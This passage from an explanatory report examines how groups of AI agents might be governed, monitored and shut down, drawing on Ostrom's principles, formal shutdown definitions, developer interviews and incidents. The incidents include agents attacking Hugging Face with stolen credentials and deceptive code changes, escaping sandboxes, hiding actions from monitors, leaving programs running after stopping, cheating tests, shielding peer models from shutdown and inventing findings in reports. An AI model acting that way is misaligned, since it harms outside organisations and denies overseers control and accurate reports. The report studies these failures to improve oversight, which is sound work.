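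Rejecting a cheat didn't undo the harm of showing it, either. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record then cheated. They may simply have learned a method from the record. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests, and making sure warnings arrive before acceptance. In DeepMind's library, this would have meant holding back each proof until someone had checked it.

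These results come mostly from one OpenAI model working on problems it couldn't pass honestly. Other models behaved differently. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### Seven principles

DeepMind's researchers drew on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources through rules about membership, monitoring, sanctions and disputes. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, also starts from her work, and derives seven principles:

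1. Agents that benefit from a shared resource should contribute to it.
2. Those with authority should answer for their decisions, and others should be able to appeal.
3. Jobs that pull in different directions, such as producing work and judging it, should be separate.
4. Groups should pursue several approaches and keep their members' judgements independent.
5. Criticism should bring rewards and lead to corrections.
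6. People should set the group's purposes and acceptable risks, and agents should choose the means.
7. People should test the rules and revise them.

Törnberg applies the principles to science done by machines. For example, a journal might require an agent's operator to earn credits by reviewing other papers before submitting one. He has built a journal of this kind, MoltJournal, which follows five of the principles. He presents it as an illustration and doesn't yet report whether its rules work better than others.

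The sixth principle determines the purpose of all the others. Without it, an institution could make a group of agents more cooperative and more accurate in pursuing a goal nobody wanted. Törnberg therefore distinguishes collective capability (what a group can accomplish) from collective alignment (whether it stays within human purposes and limits), and wants experiments to measure both.

Research funders usually judge the question, the method and the researchers together, partly because good researchers are scarce. If agents made research plentiful, a public funder could set a goal, such as a cheap malaria vaccine, and pay for progress once others had verified it. The agents would decide which ideas to try. Törnberg warns that the agents might then pursue whatever the funder measured and ignore unexpected discoveries, so people would need to leave room for exploration and be able to revise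 the goal.

The line between purposes and means isn't always clear. Suppose the agents working on the vaccine decide that they need a million patients' medical records. To them this is a means, but the patients would probably want a say. This is why the principle also leaves people to decide which risks are acceptable. A limit on risk can rule out a harmful method that nobody thought of when setting the goal. The limit still has to be enforced, since many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that they were exceeding their authority and carried on.

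The principle also does not specify which people should decide. Törnberg says that human authority must be accountable to those it affects. He adds that experiments can show whether agents keep to a purpose, but not whether the purpose is legitimate.

### Reputations, penalties and copies

Human institutions rely heavily on people having reputations to lose. An accountant who commits fraud may never work in the profession again, but an agent's operator can delete it and start a copy under a new name. To address this, both Törnberg and Tomašev and colleagues propose holding the operator or owner accountable. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes technical systems that trace an agent's actions to a person or legal entity, partly to discourage misuse.

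This works better between companies than within one. If a single company owns a thousand agents, fining one and compensating another leaves the company no poorer. Fines could influence the agents in the Cournot market directly because their task was to make a profit. An agent that wants only to pass a test has no reason to care about money. To deter it, a penalty would have to take away something its goal depends on, such as computing time.

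Agents can also game penalties. In the Cournot experiment, a fined firm could get relief only if an index of market concentration, the sum of the firms' squared market shares, was no higher than 0.65. A firm with 77% of a product's sales would still qualify. In the example with two products, the stronger firm would have about 64% under normal competition. A firm that knew the limit could therefore take a considerably larger share than it would have under competition and still get relief.

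Tomašev and colleagues would keep the triggers for intervention hidden and change them over time. That conflicts with the governance graph, whose rules are public so that agents can respond to them and people can inspect them. A tax office does some of both by publishing the rates and fines but not how it picks which returns to audit. An institution for agents could do the same, though a wrongly accused agent would then need to be able to appeal to someone who could see the hidden trigger.

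Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, which is a problem for any system in which agents judge one another. Törnberg would choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and have them record their verdicts before seeing anyone else's. This should help, but models from different companies aren't necessarily independent. In the Cournot experiment, mixed pairs without rules had an average collusion score of 3.22, compared with 2.98 for pairs of the same model.

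Reviewers may also go easy on their peers. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports on tests of seven models by researchers at two Californian universities. The results suggest that an agent managing another may not assess it accurately if it thinks a bad review could get the other agent shut down. One remedy, based on Törnberg's third principle, would be to keep the reviewer from knowing the consequences of its verdict. Another is to use ordinary code, like the detector in the Cournot market, but code can check only what someone has found a way to measure.

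### Who makes the rules

DeepMind's researchers also recommend collective-choice rules, which would let agents help govern themselves. This is harder to justify for agents than for the communities Ostrom studied. Villagers who make rules for a shared pasture are deciding about their own livelihoods, but agents work towards other people's purposes. When Anthropic's three agents agreed on their contest, for example, they gave away requests they had no right to give away.

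Rules that agents make for themselves can serve a bad aim as well as a good one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had vetoes, file owners and waiting periods, which made their joint work more orderly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents could reshape, capture or even write the infrastructure that governs them, though it says nobody has yet observed this at scale. Tomašev and colleagues add that powerful people could also capture this infrastructure.

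Ostrom distinguished rules for everyday activity, rules for making collective decisions, and constitutional rules about who has authority. This suggests a way to divide decisions between agents and people. Agents could decide how to share a server or how long to wait for a veto, but only people could change the group's purposes, the risks it may take, and the procedure for changing these. A controller that follows a published graph could enforce part of this division, provided the agents couldn't edit the graph.

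A governance graph couldn't enforce all the norms among agents, because informal conventions develop alongside the formal rules and may matter more. The busiest coordinator on OpenAI's message board held no office, but other agents followed its orders. A governance graph would show all of these agents as "active" unless its detector checked for that kind of influence.

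## What human oversight of a collective requires

Letting only humans set the goals of a group of AI agents achieves little if nobody notices when the agents abandon those goals. In July, OpenAI's staff had set every agent's task and could presumably have switched all the agents off, yet the attack on Hugging Face went on for days.

### Four powers and two conditions

People control a group if a different decision from them would change what it does, and if they know enough to decide well. The first condition covers four separate powers that a restaurant owner might have over her kitchen. She sets its purpose when she writes the menu. She approves each step if no dish leaves the kitchen until she has tasted it. She has a veto if dishes go out unless she objects, and she can stop everything by closing the kitchen.

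Requiring a supervisor's approval and giving her a veto have different drawbacks when she can't examine every step. Suppose a group of agents takes 3,000 steps an hour and she can examine 30. If every step needs her approval, the group works at 1% of its speed. If she has only a veto, the group keeps its speed, but 99% of the steps go ahead unexamined. Stopping the whole group takes a single decision, however large the group is, but it ends the useful work along with the harmful. Being able to stop the group also doesn't let her decide its goals.

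The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where a soldier who fires whenever a screen prompts him to has control only in name. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to changes in people's relevant reasons. The tracing condition requires the system's actions to be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises their own responsibility for its actions.

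A delivery robot that turns back when a street fills with schoolchildren does well on tracking, even if nobody ordered it to turn back. The agents on OpenAI's message board did badly on tracing because, although a researcher had launched each one, the researchers seem not to have known that the agents had started working together.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define control mathematically for the case of shutting a system down. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep its user talking. It could steer the conversation so that she never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window after she has. They require three things:

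- **Obedience:** if the person asks for shutdown, the system and all its subagents shut down. In symbols, P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1, where *H* = 0 is the request and *S* = 0 is the shutdown. The "do" extends the rule to requests that the person would never make in practice.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the system continue is worth less to her than stopping it.
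- **Caution:** shutting down does no harm on average, so its expected value to her is at least zero.

Together these guarantee that the system does the person no harm on average. When continuing would be worse than stopping, she asks for shutdown and the system obeys. Otherwise, continuing is worth at least as much as stopping, which is worth at least zero. Without caution, a system could escape shutdown by making itself indispensable.

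A system can also produce good results without being under control. Suppose the chatbot manipulates its user and does the opposite of what she tells it, but has worked out what she really wants and always shuts down at the right moment. Carey and Everitt call such a system "shutdown aligned". If she changed her mind and wanted it to obey, it would still disobey. The delivery robot is likewise not under control if it turns back for children but ignores its owner's order to stop.

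### A stop button and no reason to press it

Suppose a supervisor of a group of AI agents has a stop button that works perfectly, but her screen shows only the word "running". Letting the group run is worth +10 to her if it goes well and −50 if it goes badly, and stopping it immediately is worth 0.

If 10% of runs go badly, a run is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. Given what the overseer knows, leaving the group alone is the right choice, so she counts as vigilant even if she never presses the button. The guarantee also holds because she gains 4 on average, but she can't prevent the loss of 50 in the one run in ten that goes badly.

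If 20% of runs go badly, the supervisor's average payoff is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2. To be vigilant, she now has to stop every run immediately, which leaves her with 0. If she could tell the bad runs from the good ones, she would stop only the bad ones and gain 8 on average. Without that information, she has to give up everything the group could do for her in order to stay in control.

The formal definition is therefore too lenient in the first case, because it requires only that she make good use of what she knows. It does rule out deception, since the expected value depends on what the system will really do. A supervisor who leaves a harmful group running because of a flattering report isn't vigilant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions also rule out ignorance, though they are harder to calculate. She can stop the group with her button, but it doesn't respond to her reasons,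 and none of its actions can be traced to someone who understands it.

The formal version also has a practical problem, because vigilance and caution both refer to what the person truly values. A designer who could write those values down could simply tell the system to pursue them. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and offer the definition as a target for methods that need less information.

People can also drift into this supervisor's position. An opinion piece in Social Europe describes how each decision to give agents more tools or longer runs may be reasonable, while the gap grows between people's formal authority and their actual control.

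### What developers do in practice

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee the agents that write code for them. Twelve used agents daily, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years. All three researchers work at Microsoft. So do 12 of the developers, partly because secrecy agreements made people at other companies reluctant to talk.

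The developers described four kinds of oversight:

1. Before handing over a task, they set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete.
2. They planned the work with the agent and split it into pieces small enough to test.
3. While the agent worked, they could read its reasoning and interrupt it.
4. Afterwards, they reviewed and corrected the result.

They rarely did the third. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning unprompted, and the others mostly glanced at it. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an agent taking unusually long. Intervening didn't always help. One developer found that redirecting an agent didn't get it back on track, and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

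Several developers doubted they had much control over how an agent worked. One used an agent that another team had set up, and didn't know who had chosen the model. Experienced users said standing instructions, which an agent reads before every task, made a large difference to its work, but most of the group relied on ordinary prompts.

Review was the most thorough part of the developers' oversight, but they still took shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was right. They skimmed, and tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer had released a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, after checking that every line "looked legit". Another gave two different agents the same prompt and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement is weak evidence if both agents make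 the same mistakes. However, one developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Planning beforehand and reviewing afterwards may well be enough for a small task that an agent finishes in minutes. The sample is too small to show how common each habit is, and agents now work for much longer than they did in mid-2025. But for a group of agents, the most important part of oversight is supervision during the work, which these developers skipped. The message board didn't exist when OpenAI's researchers set the tasks, and by the time there was a result to review, the agents had broken into another company.

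### The cost of reading everything

The inquiry into that attack had a nearly complete record, which most supervisors lack. Wijk and colleagues estimate that analysing it took about $400,000 worth of OpenAI model usage, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 for each of about 1,300 transcripts.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one transcript and 65 years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators had six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, which often managed subagents. OpenAI raised the investigators' usage limit for the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

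The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which the investigators struggled to check. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two datasets and reported them.

The analysts could also be too forgiving. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository at Hugging Face, under an innocent description. The analyst that wrote this up never made clear that the agent had been malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have been too harsh because the agent had obtained the message board's approval, even though approval from other members of the collective does not excuse such an act.

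Wijk and colleagues think that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but that people alone could not have done the work in the time available. The record was also read after the attack, whereas a supervisor who wanted to stop the attack would have had to understand it while it was growing.

### What one agent's log leaves out

Reading more of the agents' records wouldn't be enough if people reviewed each agent separately. If forty people get food poisoning at one restaurant and each sees a different doctor, every doctor sees an ordinary upset stomach, and only someone who combines the medical records can trace the illness to the restaurant.

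The investigators had a similar experience with the word PHASEONE. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The word kept appearing, and they took it for a phase of some joint project. On the third visit, when they had a further 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the board, they learned that it was an agent's name. It usually referred to the newcomer that had been handing out work to the others.

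Monitoring at the level of the group would measure relations between agents, such as:

- **Contact:** which agents exchange information, how much, and whether through channels that people set up. In its first three hours, the main board received 1,188 messages, on a server meant for installing software.
- **Convergence:** how many agents with different tasks are working on the same thing.
- **Origin of work:** how much of what agents are doing leads back to a person's instruction, and how much to another agent's.
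- **Succession:** whether other agents take over when one that coordinates them stops.

Convergence among agents can be obvious from their combined activity even when it can't be seen in any single log. Suppose 500 agents have unrelated tasks, and each has a 1% chance of contacting a particular outside company in a normal hour. About five will contact it, which is no cause for alarm. If 50 contact it in one hour, something has changed, although each agent's log still shows only one unremarkable contact.

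That inference assumes that the agents choose independently, and copies of one model don't. When 18 of Anthropic's 30 agents picked the same name for their work, they converged without a common purpose. The amount of communication is equally weak evidence of harm. OpenAI's agents exchanged nearly 40 times as many messages while working on the Navier–Stokes equations as they did on the message board, and people had asked them to. A monitor therefore has to compare the pattern with what people authorised. Even then, an alarm is only a reason to look more closely and doesn't show that the group has a goal of its own.

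Before the attack, OpenAI had one sign of what the agents were doing as a group, and it seems to have misread it. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents used the software server so heavily that it failed on July 4. The next day, OpenAI began a security investigation, paused some tests, dealt with a flaw that had given agents administrator access, and switched to a fresh copy of the server. This was a sensible response to a security flaw, but agents could still write to one another. OpenAI let experiments restart on July 7, and agents were writing to one another again by the following afternoon.

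Human oversight would also require records designed for it. The transcripts that OpenAI supplied didn't include the time of each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct it, using 20 exact times from OpenAI to check their method. Without a common clock, a monitor can't tell which of two agents gave the other an idea. Each agent also needs an identity that stays the same across records, or a monitor can mistake a coordinator for a phase of a project.

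### Stopping a group

A person can stop one agent by ending its program, but stopping a group may also involve dealing with subagents, agents that haven't started yet, and programs that members have left running. On the message board, some agents set up small programs that sent information to the others after the agents themselves had finished. More batches of agents joined on July 10 and 11, so shutting down every agent on the board on July 9 would have stopped only some of the eventual participants.

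The order of steps in a shutdown matters if agents can start other agents. Suppose a group has 1,000 members and an operator shuts down 100 a minute, while each remaining agent has a 15% chance per minute of starting a new one. After a minute, there are about 900 × 1.15 = 1,035 agents, more than at the beginning. If the operator first blocks new agents from starting, the whole group is shut down in ten minutes. A switch that stops all the agents at once would be even better.

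A reasonable sequence would therefore be to:

1. block new agents and cut the group's access to outside systems, where the damage is hardest to repair;
2. stop all the running agents together, including any that seem harmless;
3. end the programs they left behind and replace every password they might have seen;
4. copy the shared memory for investigators, then put it out of reach of future agents.

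No published experiment has compared this order with others, and it won't suit every group. Carey and Everitt point out that switching off a system that runs an electricity network could itself be dangerous. They say a shutdown should ideally end the system's influence on the world and hand control back to people responsibly. For a group moving a company's records to a new database, this might mean finishing the current record before stopping. Designers have to plan for this by making sure every step leaves the records usable. Otherwise, the supervisor will hesitate to shut the group down, which is the problem the caution condition addresses.

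The shared memory needs particular care because a project that has lost all its members can restart from it. When the software reset one of OpenAI's agents, the agent's own memory went back to an earlier state, but its messages on the board remained, so it could have relearned from them what it had forgotten. Some of the agents also kept files on an outside service and in Hugging Face datasets, which OpenAI couldn't simply erase. Wiping the shared memory also doesn't change the model, as the new board in July showed.

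Locking a group of agents out of one target does not necessarily stop the group. The attack on Hugging Face ended partly because many of the agents had finished by July 12 and partly because Hugging Face, by its own account, cut the rest off from its systems on July 13. The agents' activity inside OpenAI continued. By July 19, according to OpenAI, agents had administrator rights over a cluster of computers that ran the software server.

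Some effects of a collective remain after all its agents have stopped. A company can replace a stolen password, but it can't make someone forget a file they have copied. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes a milder case from the summer. OpenAI's agents found information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission that was already public, and went beyond their instructions by posting it elsewhere on the internet. If the information had been secret, a shutdown order in September couldn't have recalled it.

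### How OpenAI's pause ended

OpenAI's pause in September was much larger because it covered the training of its most capable models. The pause came after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future.

OpenAI resumed frontier model training on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the pause began 11 days earlier, which would be September 20. Condon dates the decision to pause to September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed the incidents involving government websites, so the full pause may have been shorter.

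OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, says that before resuming frontier AI training, the company had teams of agents running its strongest models try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and errors in how OpenAI had set up its own services. These let agents escape their environments, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI says it fixed these problems and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

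The pause shows that people at OpenAI could still stop their largest projects and restart them. It is weaker evidence that the new safeguards work, because OpenAI set the condition for resuming, ran the tests and judged the results. OpenAI claims only that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their actions from its monitors, so routes that are harder to exploit may still exist.

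Outside checks have been partial. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a separate pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Those organisations had no stop button, and some may have first learned of the agents from OpenAI's warning.

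### Who can step in, and who must

Whether anyone can stop a whole group depends on who runs its members. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government's industry department, sorts deployments on this basis. It appeared on August 10, 2026, and doesn't commit the government to anything. It describes three arrangements:

- Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can act on the whole group by itself. An insurer that processes claims with its own agents is in this position.
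- Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules. None of them can control the whole alone.
- In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure that has no central authority.

Deployments further down this list depend more on shared rules and public infrastructure for their safety, and the organisation that started an agent can do less by itself. The report advises companies to work out which arrangement they are in before deploying agents, and to recognise the limits of what they can control. For policymakers, it identifies who could act on each risk and which risks nobody can act on. It doesn't recommend particular policies.

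Agents can also move from one governance arrangement to another without permission. OpenAI ran all the agents in its July tests, so it nominally had singular governance. Once the agents were working through other companies' computers, OpenAI could no longer stop everything they had started. A company that plans for singular governance therefore also needs to know whom to contact if its agents reach systems it doesn't control.

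The main legal duty to provide human oversight comes from the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Article 14 requires systems classed as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, override it and stop it. This comes close to requiring vigilance from the overseers as well as obedience from the system. A supervisor whose screen shows only "running" wouldn't meet the standard, and a developer who skims an agent's plan might not either. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect the law to conflict with the shortcuts they observed.

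Most agents may fall outside these duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU laws or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Size alone doesn't make a swarm that writes software high-risk. The companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce risks.

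Gardhouse and colleagues also find the oversight rules ill-suited to systems built to work largely without people. Social Europe objects that the Act focuses mainly on individual models. It compares this with bank regulation before the financial crisis, when supervisors checked each bank but not the banking system as a whole. An assessor could follow the Act's rules for a single agent without ever asking whom it exchanges messages with.

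The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, even a company that uses a group of agents to help decide university admissions has no duty under Article 14 to make sure that someone can stop the group.
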